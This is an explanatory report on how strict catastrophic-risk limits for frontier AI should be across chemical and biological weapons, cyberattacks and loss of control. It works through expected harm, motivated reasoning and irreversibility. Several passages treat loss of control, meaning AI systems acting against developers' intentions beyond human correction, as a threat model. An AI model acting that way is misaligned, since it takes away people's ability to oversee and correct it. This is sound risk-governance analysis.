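# When should catastrophic AI risks be held to unequal standards of strictness?

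## What would it mean to treat different AI risks equally strictly?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems set limits on catastrophic risk in advance, and regulators have begun to require such limits. A developer that passes a limit has to add safeguards, hold back a release or stop work. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish limits of this kind for severe risks. Developers that have done so usually set a separate limit for each kind of catastrophe, so they have to decide whether the limits should be equally strict.

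Some people argue that an irreversible harm deserves a tighter limit than one from which a country can recover. Others argue the same for harms that could kill many people at once, have no upper limit, have unknown probabilities, or frighten the public. Some also argue for a looser limit on risks that are very hard to reduce. To weigh these arguments, one first needs to know what equal treatment would look like.

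### Three domains

Three risk domains recur in developers' policies. The first is chemical and biological weapons, which an AI system might help someone make who could not have made them alone. The second is cyberattacks, with critical infrastructure among the most worrying targets. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of their developers and users in ways that people cannot correct. This can happen without a human attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an emerging consensus on nearly the same list in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), though it adds radiological and nuclear threats to the weapons domain and uses the term "advanced autonomous behavior" where others use "loss of control".

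The reasons for giving each domain its own limit are mostly practical. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that developers can estimate risk more reliably in domains with good data, that capability thresholds often cover a single domain, and that different government departments may hold information about different threats. These reasons don't imply that one domain deserves a stricter limit than another.

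Expert opinion also favours several limits. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, having different risk thresholds for different types of harm scored 1.22, and having a single threshold for unacceptable risk scored −0.67. These scores are little evidence about strictness, however, because the survey's examples of types of harm were deaths and economic damage, and two limits in different units can still be equally strict.

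### Measuring strictness

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses a definition of risk from a product-safety standard, the probability of harm to people together with its severity. Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome times its severity, added up across all outcomes over a stated period. A 10% chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people comes to 10 expected deaths a year, although in nine years out of ten nobody dies.

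A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have had them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

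AI developers mostly publish capability thresholds instead. These are levels of model ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. A developer can test for this ability, but the test result alone does not give the number of deaths to expect, which also depends on how many people would try to make such a weapon, whether they could get access to the model, and how well prepared everyone else is.

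The less expected harm a limit allows, the stricter it is. The natural starting point is the equal-harm rule, which gives every risk domain the same allowance of expected harm. The strictness ratio measures how far a domain's limit departs from this rule. It is the expected harm the rule allows divided by the expected harm the domain's limit allows, so a ratio above 1 means the limit is stricter than the rule, and a ratio below 1 means it is looser.

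### A worked example

Suppose the rule allows each domain 10 expected deaths a year. This figure and the death tolls below are only illustrative, and the tolls use a single kind of event to represent each domain.

| Risk domain | Deaths if the event happens | Highest probability allowed per year | Expected deaths per year | Strictness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
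| Biological weapons | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 8 billion | 1 in 800 million | 10 | 1 |

All three limits allow the same expected harm, even though the probability allowed for the cyber event is 80 million times the probability allowed for loss of control. The probabilities differ only because a larger death toll needs a smaller probability to give the same expected harm. Comparing the probabilities alone would make the limit on loss of control look far stricter than the others. Limits depart from the rule only when the expected harms they allow differ.

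If a regulator tightens the limit on loss of control in the bottom row to 1 in 8 billion a year, the allowance falls to one expected death and the strictness ratio rises to 10. A limit of 1 in a million would be 800 times looser than the rule, with 8,000 expected deaths a year and a ratio of 0.00125, even though it is 100,000 times lower than the 10% limit for the cyber event. On these numbers, holding loss of control to a stricter standard than other risks requires a limit below 1 in 800 million. Most limits that look especially cautious about the largest catastrophes could therefore be looser than equal treatment requires.

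Real domains have many possible outcomes, and the allowance has to cover all of them. The 10 expected deaths a year allowed for cyberattack might be split between a 5% yearly chance of an event that kills 100 people and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of one that kills 500,000, which contribute 5 expected deaths each. Limiting only the first event would not cap the domain's total expected deaths.

How risks are divided into domains also affects how much total risk is allowed. If a regulator split chemical from biological weapons and gave each its own allowance of 10, the total for weapons would double without anyone having decided to accept more risk. Koessler and colleagues state the general principle that a threshold covering fewer scenarios should be lower, and give an example from US rocket launches. Regulators there once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic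 release and blast, then merged them into a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three. The equal-harm rule likewise requires someone to settle the list of domains before giving each an equal allowance.

### From expected deaths to model abilities

Nobody can test a model for expected deaths directly, but a risk threshold can be applied largely through a capability threshold. In Koessler and colleagues' method, a developer or regulator first defines the risk threshold, then builds a risk model that maps the paths from a system's capabilities to harm, and finally looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would pass the threshold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks each path into how often someone starts down it, the probability that the whole sequence takes place, and the harm that results.

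The biological row of the table can serve as an example, with invented inputs. Suppose that a group seriously attempts an attack once every ten years, that a successful attack kills 1 million people, and that without AI an attempt succeeds 1 time in 50,000. Expected harm without AI is then 0.1 × 1/50,000 × 1,000,000, or 2 deaths a year. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer an absolute limit on the increase that AI causes. A limit of 10 extra deaths a year would allow a total of 12, which corresponds to a success rate of about 1 in 8,300. The capability threshold therefore belongs at the level of ability that would multiply an attacker's chance of success by six. This multiple is sensitive to the inputs. If attempts came twice as often, the same limit would lower it to 3.5.

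Once a model passes the threshold, safeguards have to bring the residual risk (what remains with the safeguards in place) back under the allowance. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) work through this step for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Using inputs chosen for illustration, they calculate that a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, open to the public through an ordinary API, would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To stay under a benchmark of $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

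### The case for the equal-harm rule

The main argument comes from Koessler and colleagues, who argue that well-set risk thresholds direct safety resources consistently across different risks. These thresholds can express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so a company or regulator can set them at the same level. Capability thresholds set without an underlying risk threshold offer no such assurance, because two that look alike on paper may correspond to very different levels of risk. The vocabulary makes this difference hard to notice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) singles out the phrase "meaningful uplift", common in discussions of biological weapons, as naming a real concern without the numbers that consistent enforcement needs.

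Inconsistent limits can direct effort to the wrong risk. Suppose a developer's limits tolerate 100 expected deaths a year from cyberattacks and 1 from biological weapons, and its current risks are 90 and 2. The developer must then reduce biological risk by one expected death a year, but it doesn't have to reduce cyber risk at all. That effort would be better directed at cyber risk, unless a death from biological weapons is worse or cyber risk is much more expensive to reduce.

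Equal limits do not guarantee the best use of a budget, because spending may save the most lives per dollar in a domain that already meets its limit. Koessler and colleagues also concede that a company could allocate its resources consistently using risk estimates alone, without thresholds. So the argument about allocating resources supports a common measure of risk more strongly than it supports equal limits. The case for equal limits rests on a simpler idea, that a person killed by a pathogen counts for as much as a person killed when a hospital loses power. On this view, the equal-harm rule is a default, and anyone who wants to depart from it should give a reason.

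Koessler and colleagues do not insist that all AI risks be treated equally strictly. They report that regulators have set limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying other industries, or, more rarely, weighing costs against benefits. Copied limits could differ widely, since the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. For AI, which may have no comparable industry, they think a systematic cost-benefit analysis may be necessary, and they name several considerations that would change a limit. Larger benefits can justify a looser limit. So can higher costs of reducing the risk, although many regulators instead keep a fixed ceiling and, in a band below it, require further reductions until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

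They think it prudent to leave a larger margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms, but they do not say how much larger. For the number of deaths, they do give a formula. The Dutch nuclear industry allows an accident that kills 10 × N people a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 divided by N². An accident that kills 10 people may therefore have a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 1,000 a probability of 1 in a billion. The expected deaths allowed fall from one in 10,000 years to one in a million years. This is a deliberate departure from equal harm, with a strictness ratio of 100 for the larger accident relative to the smaller one.

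### What the rule needs in order to work

The rule's main weakness is practical. It needs harms in one unit, and it needs probability estimates good enough to use.

Deaths are a natural measure of a pandemic's harm but a poor measure of most cybercrime, whose victims lose money. Anterola and colleagues count cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, and they note that the value of a statistical life, the dollar figure governments use to weigh safety spending, can connect the two. The exchange rate matters a lot. Their benchmark, California's SB-53, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage. The law doesn't set an exchange rate, but treating these thresholds as equivalent gives 20 million dollars a person, and the allowance of 10 deaths becomes 200 million dollars a year. Their illustrative figure for added cyber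 harm is more than 300 times as large. About 73% of that harm comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, so a regulator who counted only deaths might find the same model well within its limit.

Probabilities are harder to estimate, and Anterola and colleagues show that the difficulty varies by domain. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate of global damage of about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. Their finding that harm from public access to the most capable models exceeds the 1 billion dollar benchmark holds across that range, though the exact totals depend on their own assumptions. They give no expected-harm figure for biological weapons, because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there is no record to check an estimate against. They do not model loss of control directly. The closest topic they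 cover is the automation of AI research, which could make loss of control more likely, but they judge modelling its paths to harm "not currently feasible". They instead propose a trigger that applies when AI progress is at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

An equal allowance of 10 deaths a year could thus be checked roughly in one domain and barely in the other two. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a workshop during the AI Action Summit, where experts warned against applying the same standard to every domain when the evidence differs so much. The warning is fair about verification, but it gives no reason to value deaths differently from one domain to another. Whether missing evidence should itself tighten a limit is a separate question. Some participants also objected that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss thresholds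 for it.

Koessler and colleagues say the main limitation of risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable, so they want thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They still want companies and regulators to start using thresholds now, because companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they develop or release a model.

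## What separates a principled reason from a rationalization?

A company that has settled in practice how much risk it accepts in each domain can usually find a reason for the differences afterwards. Engineered pandemics are frightening, cyberattacks are hard to stop, and nobody knows the odds of losing control of an AI system. Any of these might justify a departure from the equal-harm rule, but it could also be a rationalization, a reason someone gives to defend a limit they chose on other grounds, for instance because the company's next model falls just below it.

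### How people argue towards a conclusion they want

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews many experiments on how wishes affect reasoning. Kunda separates accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they often accept an unwelcome conclusion when they can't build one. But their search for material is biased. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures, without noticing that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

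On this account, motivated people reach the conclusion they want unless they can't find a plausible justification for it. People who set limits on catastrophic AI risk can easily find one. Someone who wants a strict limit in one domain can point to irreversibility or public fear, someone who wants a loose one can point to the cost of reducing the risk, and both may be right about the facts.

*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) uses "rationalization" for cases where something that is not evidence for a conclusion, such as self-interest, makes a person favour it and then biases their search for justifications. In the paper's example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her wet ones last week, so she keeps the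 money. If she had watched a stranger do the same, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

To spot such cases, Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest asking whether Dana would have stayed as confident without these justifications, and whether she would have found them good enough if she had not wanted the money. They treat the answers as symptoms of rationalization rather than a definition of it, since even a habitual rationalizer sometimes happens to find a strong reason.

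Training in philosophy doesn't seem to protect people much from rationalizing. In experiments that Schwitzgebel helped run, the order of a series of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers' judgments as much as other people's. When they then chose whether to endorse general principles, the philosophers were at least as likely as the others to pick ones that fitted the judgments the order had produced. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) compared rationalization to crime, which requires a motive and an opportunity. A developer that sets its own limits has both, because its revenue depends on releasing models and its risk estimates are imprecise enough to dispute.

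As Schwitzgebel (2007) points out in *What is "Rationalization"?*, a person can rationalize with a sound justification if the wrong aims led her to use it. Suppose an official wants a tight limit on chemical and biological weapons because an attack would end her career, and she defends it by saying that pathogens spread from person to person. That is true of many pathogens, but if she insists on the same limit for nerve agents, which are not contagious, then contagion isn't why she chose it.

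The psychologist Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, calls rationalization a "useful fiction". Instinct, habit and social norms shape much of what people do, and they often reflect useful knowledge that nobody has put into words. For example, an infant may back away from a ledge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the child later concludes that it backed away because heights are dangerous, that reason played no part in the action, but it is true and will help next time. Similarly, officials who feel that loss of control deserves a stricter limit, and only then look for arguments, might be putting useful knowledge into words.

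That defence is weaker for catastrophic AI risks than for ledges. Cushman argues that instincts are informative because natural selection, learning or culture shaped them, but no one has lived through an AI catastrophe. Ellis and Schwitzgebel, in a reply published alongside Cushman's article, add that the more familiar form of rationalization is harmful. People use it to justify what they are about to do, as Dana did, and when someone refutes their reason they offer another, so their actual ground for the belief is never criticized.

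### Five tests

A principled reason for holding domains to unequal standards should pass five tests, which this report draws from that literature and from the definition of expected harm.

1. The reason rests on a feature that differs between risk domains.
2. Expected harm does not already include that feature.
3. The reason implies a direction, stricter or looser, and at least a rough size.
4. Its advocates apply it wherever the feature appears, including where that costs them.
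5. They stated it before they knew the result it defends.

Many sound worries don't justify unequal standards because they apply equally to every domain. For example, AI models may gain abilities faster than developers can study them, but that holds for biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control alike. It may be a good argument for cutting every domain's allowance from 10 expected deaths a year to 1, but the allowances would still be equal.

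Double counting is harder to spot. Suppose the allowance is 10 expected deaths a year and a regulator estimates that a large pandemic would kill 1 million people, which permits a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000. The regulator then realises that such a pandemic would overwhelm hospitals and raises the estimate to 3 million, so the permitted probability falls to 1 in 300,000. The equal-harm rule requires this reduction, because it keeps expected deaths at 10 a year. If the regulator then cuts the probability by another factor of three "because the pandemic would be so large", it counts the pandemic's size twice. The limit becomes 1 in 900,000 and the allowance shrinks to about 3.3 deaths a year, a strictness ratio of 3.

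A second penalty could be legitimate if it accounted for something the death toll leaves out. Someone might hold that a death matters more when a million other people die at the same time, but that is a separate moral claim and needs its own defence. If the estimate has missed a harm, it is better to add that harm to the estimate, so that others can check its size. Double counting can also loosen a limit. Most cyberattacks would kill far fewer people than a pandemic, but the equal-harm rule already allows them a much higher probability for that reason, so loosening the limit further would count the low death toll twice.

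A reason that doesn't indicate how much stricter a limit should be can be used to justify almost any number. "Extra caution" could justify a strictness ratio of 1.1 or 1,000. The Dutch nuclear rule shows that regulators can be more specific, since its formula sets how much stricter the limit becomes as the death toll grows. Usually a rough range would be enough. If someone can argue for a ratio between 2 and 10, they need a further reason to set a limit 500 times stricter than the rule, or one that merely matches it. People can also get the direction wrong without noticing, for instance by citing special caution to defend the earlier limit of 1 in a million on loss of control, which was looser than the rule.

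Comparing cases often exposes excuses. In a 2002 experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner that Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe, participants assessed college applicants who were strong in either school achievement or entrance-exam scores, then ranked how much each criterion should matter. Those who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rank whichever criterion a Black applicant was weak on as more important. Either ranking is defensible on its own, so the bias shows only when the rankings are compared across applicants.

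The equivalent check on a developer is whether it applies its reason even where doing so is against its interests. If it tightens its limit on biological weapons because the probabilities are unknown, it should do the same for loss of control, where the probabilities are no better known, or explain why the two differ. That holds even if its most profitable product is an autonomous agent.

Timing matters because bias can enter as people take in the evidence. Kunda reports experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people expected to have to justify their judgments to others. This reduced their bias only if they learned of it before seeing the evidence, and made no difference if they learned of it afterward, even before giving their judgment. A committee that first discusses what level of risk is acceptable after seeing a new model's test results is in much the same position as the people who learned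 too late. The experiments used laboratory tasks, such as judging guilt in a simulated murder trial, so they are only suggestive about company committees. Accountability can also backfire. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions were more likely to make them less extreme when the researchers added irrelevant information.

### Commitments and records

Koessler and colleagues make a similar case for fixing risk thresholds in advance. Companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have estimated it, and a threshold they have already set makes this harder. But a company that can no longer adjust the threshold has more reason to produce a low estimate, and the estimates are uncertain enough to make that possible. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or that companies bring in outside assessors. A company could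 also ask different assessors to judge different steps of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent and releasing it, which would make it harder for any one of them to bias the overall estimate.

Commitments made in advance are of little use to outsiders who can't see when or why they change. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. They also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They argue that without change logs and stated justifications, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

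An explicit risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk a company will accept, would give outsiders something to compare each new version against. Without one, the tolerance is implicit in the company's choice of safeguards, where outsiders cannot easily examine it. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining a tolerance, and the companies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores are based on what companies had written down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

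Written reasons can be useful even when they are insincere. In another reply to Cushman, Altay and Mercier (2020) argue that people rationalize to manage their reputations, and that rationalizations affect behaviour because peers hold people accountable. If this carries over to companies, a developer that publishes a convenient reason may find it awkward to drop that reason later, when it calls for a stricter limit elsewhere.

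### Bad motives and early mistakes

Consistency and timing are facts about the people who offer a reason, and a critic can fairly reply that a bad motive doesn't make the reason false. Schwitzgebel and Ellis raise this objection themselves, using the discovery of benzene's structure. It doesn't matter if the idea came to a chemist in a dream, as long as the chemist can defend it afterwards. They answer that moral arguments are harder to check than chemical ones, so weak arguments for a conclusion may survive if a community's biases all favor it. They accept, however, that a person can start from a bias, later find fully adequate grounds, and base the belief on those grounds from then on.

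A reason can be sound even if a developer offers it at a suspicious time or applies it inconsistently. Suppose a developer announces, a week after its model crosses a cyber threshold, that cyber risk deserves a looser limit because society can recover from cyberattacks. An outsider can still work out how large a departure from equal strictness this argument supports, apply the same argument to every domain, and check whether the developer's new limit matches. The bad timing is a reason to do this work independently instead of relying on the developer's judgment of the argument's strength.

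Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that people can also use a hasty charge of rationalization to dismiss views they dislike, and they cite evidence that people see much less bias in themselves than in others. It is safer to begin with what anyone can check on paper, such as whether the feature cited to justify unequal standards really differs between domains and whether the death toll already accounts for it.

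The other objection is that limits set early will sometimes be wrong, and a ban on changing them would lock in the mistakes. Koessler and colleagues allow for this by saying that a company may reasonably keep a capability threshold even when its risk estimates count against it, if it has good reason to think the estimates are unreliable. This flexibility is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company could use it to rationalize a threshold it already wants to keep.

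A developer can leave less room for rationalization by committing in advance to the reason and the method, and letting the resulting number change with the evidence. In the earlier example on biological weapons, the permitted increase in an attacker's chance of success fell from sixfold to 3.5-fold if attempts came twice as often. If new intelligence showed that they came half as often, it would rise to 11-fold. The capability threshold changes in both cases while the risk threshold stays the same, and anyone with the inputs can reproduce the change. This would make it easy to notice if a developer acted at once on evidence for loosening the capability threshold but left evidence for tightening it to a later review.

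The allowance may also need revising, for instance if the public comes to accept more risk in exchange for larger benefits. A company can then publish the old and new figures and the reason for the change before it tests the model that the change would affect. If it already has the test results, it can ask whether it would have accepted equally good evidence as grounds for a stricter limit.

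## Does irreversibility justify stricter limits?

Koessler and colleagues advise leaving a larger margin of safety for irreversible harms, but they don't say how much larger. Economists have a theory that can provide a figure, but it concerns irreversible decisions, which are quite different from irreversible harms.

### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered choices such as preserving a virgin redwood forest or opening it to clear-cut logging. If the authorities preserve the forest and later find that few people care about it, they can still log it. If they log it and later find that people valued it highly, they can't put it back. Logging now therefore gives up the chance to use what the authorities learn later, a loss that ordinary accounting leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry published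 a similar result the same year.

The OECD defines quasi-option value, a term from economics, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the uncertainty will shrink over time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible.

Suppose releasing an AI model yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.2, the model is harmful and would do 70 of damage in the second period. Everyone learns the truth just before that period, whether or not the developer has released the model. The developer can release the model in a form it can withdraw, release it irrevocably, wait one period, or never release it.

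| Choice | Total if harmless (probability 0.8) | Total if harmful (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, can withdraw | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Release now, irrevocably | 20 | −50 | 6 |
| Wait, then release if harmless | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer cannot undo a release, ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats the choice as now or never. Releasing now is worth 6 and never releasing is worth 0, so the analysis favors release. But the developer can also wait and release the model only if it learns that the model is harmless. Waiting is worth 8, more than releasing now, so the developer should wait.

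Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines the quasi-option value as what waiting is worth to someone who will learn the truth, minus what it is worth to someone who won't. Here, waiting is worth 8 to a developer that will learn the truth. A developer that waited and learned nothing would face a benefit of 10 in the second period against expected damage of 14, so it would not release the model and would end up with 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 8 − 0 = 8. Under Traeger's general rule, an irrevocable release makes sense only if its ordinary net value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without new information, which is zero here.

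Traeger contrasts this with a second measure, from the theory of business investment, which counts only the gain from waiting over the better of "now" and "never", here 8 − 6 = 2. Both measures lead to the same decision, but the second is the amount the developer would lose by ignoring the option to wait.

### How much stricter?

In the same example, if the choice were now or never, an irrevocable release would be worthwhile as long as the probability of harm stayed below 2 in 7, or about 29%. If the developer can wait, the cutoff falls to 1 in 6, or about 17%. The expected damage the developer can justify then falls from 20 to about 11.7, a strictness ratio of about 1.7.

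The ratio grows if the model would be useful for longer. Suppose the model yields benefits of 10 in each of ten periods and could cause damage of 1,000. If the choice is now-or-never, the cutoff is 10%. If we would learn whether the model is dangerous after one period, the cutoff falls to about 1.1%, a ratio of about 9. If learning this takes five periods, the cutoff is about 5.3% and the ratio is only 1.9, because waiting gives up half of the benefits.

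In this simple model, irreversibility can justify making a limit stricter by at most a factor of the AI system's useful life divided by the time it takes to learn whether the system is dangerous. If a system would be useful for ten years and learning whether it is dangerous takes one year, the limit could be up to ten times stricter. A limit 1,000 times stricter would need another argument. If people can learn whether the system is dangerous only by suffering the harm, waiting has no quasi-option value.

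### When learning argues for taking more risk

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for all-or-nothing choices, and for benefits that rise in proportion to the scale of an activity. Many choices, such as how widely to deploy a system, are matters of degree. If their benefits don't rise in proportion to scale, the prospect of learning can favour a bolder first step.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a condition for whether the prospect of better information calls for a smaller or larger first step. It depends on how much a slightly larger first step would be worth in the second period, given the probabilities that people then assign to harm. Better information spreads those probabilities out towards 0 or 1. If the value of the larger step is a concave function of the probabilities (a curve that bends downward), this spreading lowers its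 average, and people should take a smaller first step. If the function is convex, they should take a larger one. If it is neither, the condition gives no answer.

Learning can favour release if we change the example. Suppose that the release is still irrevocable, but that a defence costing 20 would prevent all 70 of the damage, as a software patch might against a cyberattack. If people don't know the truth, they won't pay 20 to avoid expected damage of 14, so the release is still worth 6. If they know the truth, they pay for the defence only when they need it, and the release is worth 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 16. Waiting is still worth 8, so in this case the developer should release.

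Learning is worth 10 to a developer that has released the model and 8 to one that has waited. In the original example, it was worth nothing after an irrevocable release because there was nothing left to decide. This fits the finding in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* that learning favours caution if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. According to the paper, this holds in more cases than economists had recognised, but not all.

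Whether to act early also depends on people's preferences. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how severe the damage will be. They found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they set aside when the future becomes less certain. In the most common family of preferences, a single number γ determines both. Prudence is proportional to γ + 1 and risk aversion to γ, so the condition is γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Economists often assume that γ is at least 1, in which case the condition fails.

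Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the quasi-option argument for precaution has a weak economic basis, because other effects can outweigh it. This conclusion matters less for an irrevocable release, which is close to an all-or-nothing choice, than for decisions about how fast to scale up. Even for a release, the possibility of a later defence can reverse the advice to take precautions.

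### Caution has irreversible costs too

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) uses the option argument to propose that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. It proposes a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) argues that irreversible losses can lie on every side of a decision. Cutting fossil fuel use to slow climate change may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own, and the money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either. Richard Posner had argued that modest emissions cuts now buy an option to stop or slow warming more cheaply later. Others concluded from the same uncertainty and irreversibility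 that countries should spend less on cuts until they know more. Fisher himself wrote that, in the abstract, it isn't clear which side the argument favours.

Both deploying AI and delaying it can cause irreversible harm. A death caused by a medical tool arriving a year late is as irreversible as one caused by a cyberattack, and a company that waits may permanently lose its lead over competitors. If irreversibility justifies a stricter limit on AI, it could also justify a looser one.

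The reply is that these losses belong in the calculation and may or may not change the result. In the worked example, the developer that waits permanently gives up a benefit of 10 in the first period, and waiting is still the better choice. If waiting also lost the developer its lead, and this reduced the second-period benefit from 10 to 7.5, waiting would be worth 6, the same as an irrevocable release. So the advice changes only if the delay permanently reduces later benefits by more than a quarter. Sunstein similarly says that everything depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side. For climate change, he judges that the irreversible damage justifies the irreversible cost of deeper emissions cuts.

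A lost lead also matters less to the public than to the company that loses it, since the public loses little if a competitor provides the same benefits. A better version of the objection is that a less careful competitor will release a comparable model anyway, so waiting gives up benefits without preventing the harm. That may sometimes be true, but a company with a model ready to release has a strong motive to believe it.

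A developer can often offer a model first in a form that it can withdraw, then release it irrevocably if it proves harmless. Even if the withdrawable form yielded only half the benefit in the first period, this approach would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 13 in the example, more than either waiting or an immediate irrevocable release. Developers also learn a lot about a model from how people use it, which the example leaves out, so they might learn much less by waiting without any release.

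### Irreversible harms and irreversible decisions

Sunstein points out that any death is irreversible, so the irreversibility of deaths can't be the reason to treat one domain more strictly than another. He adds that, in a sense, every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction. A couple that spends July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. When people call a harm irreversible, they often just mean that it is worse. Pollution that kills 200 people is more serious than pollution that makes 200 people ill, and expected harm already reflects that.

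The same is true of economic damage. Suppose one cyberattack causes losses of $1 billion a year for one year, until engineers repair the damage, and another causes the same yearly losses for 30 years because nobody can repair it. If the two attacks are equally likely, the second has 30 times the expected harm, so the equal-harm rule allows it one-thirtieth of the probability. A regulator who then tightened the limit again because the damage can't be repaired would be counting that fact twice.

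Irreversible decisions are different, because expected harm doesn't include quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. The clearest example in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone who has them can use to run it. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can't recall them or force anyone to keep the safeguards. This is equally true whether the model could help make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control.

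So the option argument supports a stricter limit on publishing a model's weights than on offering the model through a company's own servers, but it does so in every domain. The premium may even be largest for cyberattack, because it rises with the speed of learning, and evidence accumulates faster on cyberattacks, which happen often, than on biological attacks or loss of control. However, the possibility of patching software lowers the premium for cyberattack, as the example with a defence showed. Anyone who cites quasi-option value for an especially strict limit on loss of control has to explain why people will soon learn how likely it is.

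Keeping a model on the developer's servers doesn't make a release fully reversible either. Someone who has learned from the model how to make a pathogen still knows it after the developer withdraws the model. In the worked example, if half the damage happened despite withdrawal, the withdrawable release would be worth 11 instead of 18, still more than waiting. If more than about 71% of the damage happened anyway, waiting would be better. This share probably differs between domains, and each domain's estimate of harm should include it.

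Withdrawing an AI model can also become harder over time. Sunstein describes a 1989 opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, considered whether to halt projects that officials had approved without a proper environmental review. Breyer worried that officials who get the review's findings after building something are unlikely to tear it down. An AI company may be just as reluctant to withdraw a model that millions of customers rely on.

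### Losing the ability to correct mistakes

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, list "loss of human oversight" alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They argue for preventing intolerable outcomes rather than responding after they occur, but they apply this argument to all eight of their risk categories, including discrimination and toxic content, so it isn't a reason to treat loss of control differently.

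Loss of control is special because it can damage people's ability to correct later mistakes. Survivors of a pandemic can develop vaccines, change the law and close the laboratory that caused it, and people can rebuild after a cyberattack. If AI systems were acting against people's intentions in ways that people could not correct, each of these responses might fail, even when the problem had nothing to do with AI.

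In the worked example, the ability to withdraw a release raised its value from 6 to 18, a gain of 12. Suppose a loss-of-control event caused direct damage of 70 and also removed the ability to withdraw from ten later activities of the same kind, which then went ahead anyway. The total loss would be 70 + 10 × 12 = 190. If the full loss is counted, the probability permitted under the equal-harm rule would fall to about 37% of the level for the direct damage alone. Extinction is the extreme case, since it would remove every later choice, and the size of the loss depends on how much value the future could have held.

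Some economists argue for leaving problems to later generations, who will probably be richer and know more. Sunstein cites Thomas Schelling, who saw no sense in making people today pay for the problems of their wealthier descendants. This is a fair reason to accept somewhat more of a harm that later generations could repair. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because it assumes that those generations will still be able to use their wealth and knowledge to fix things.

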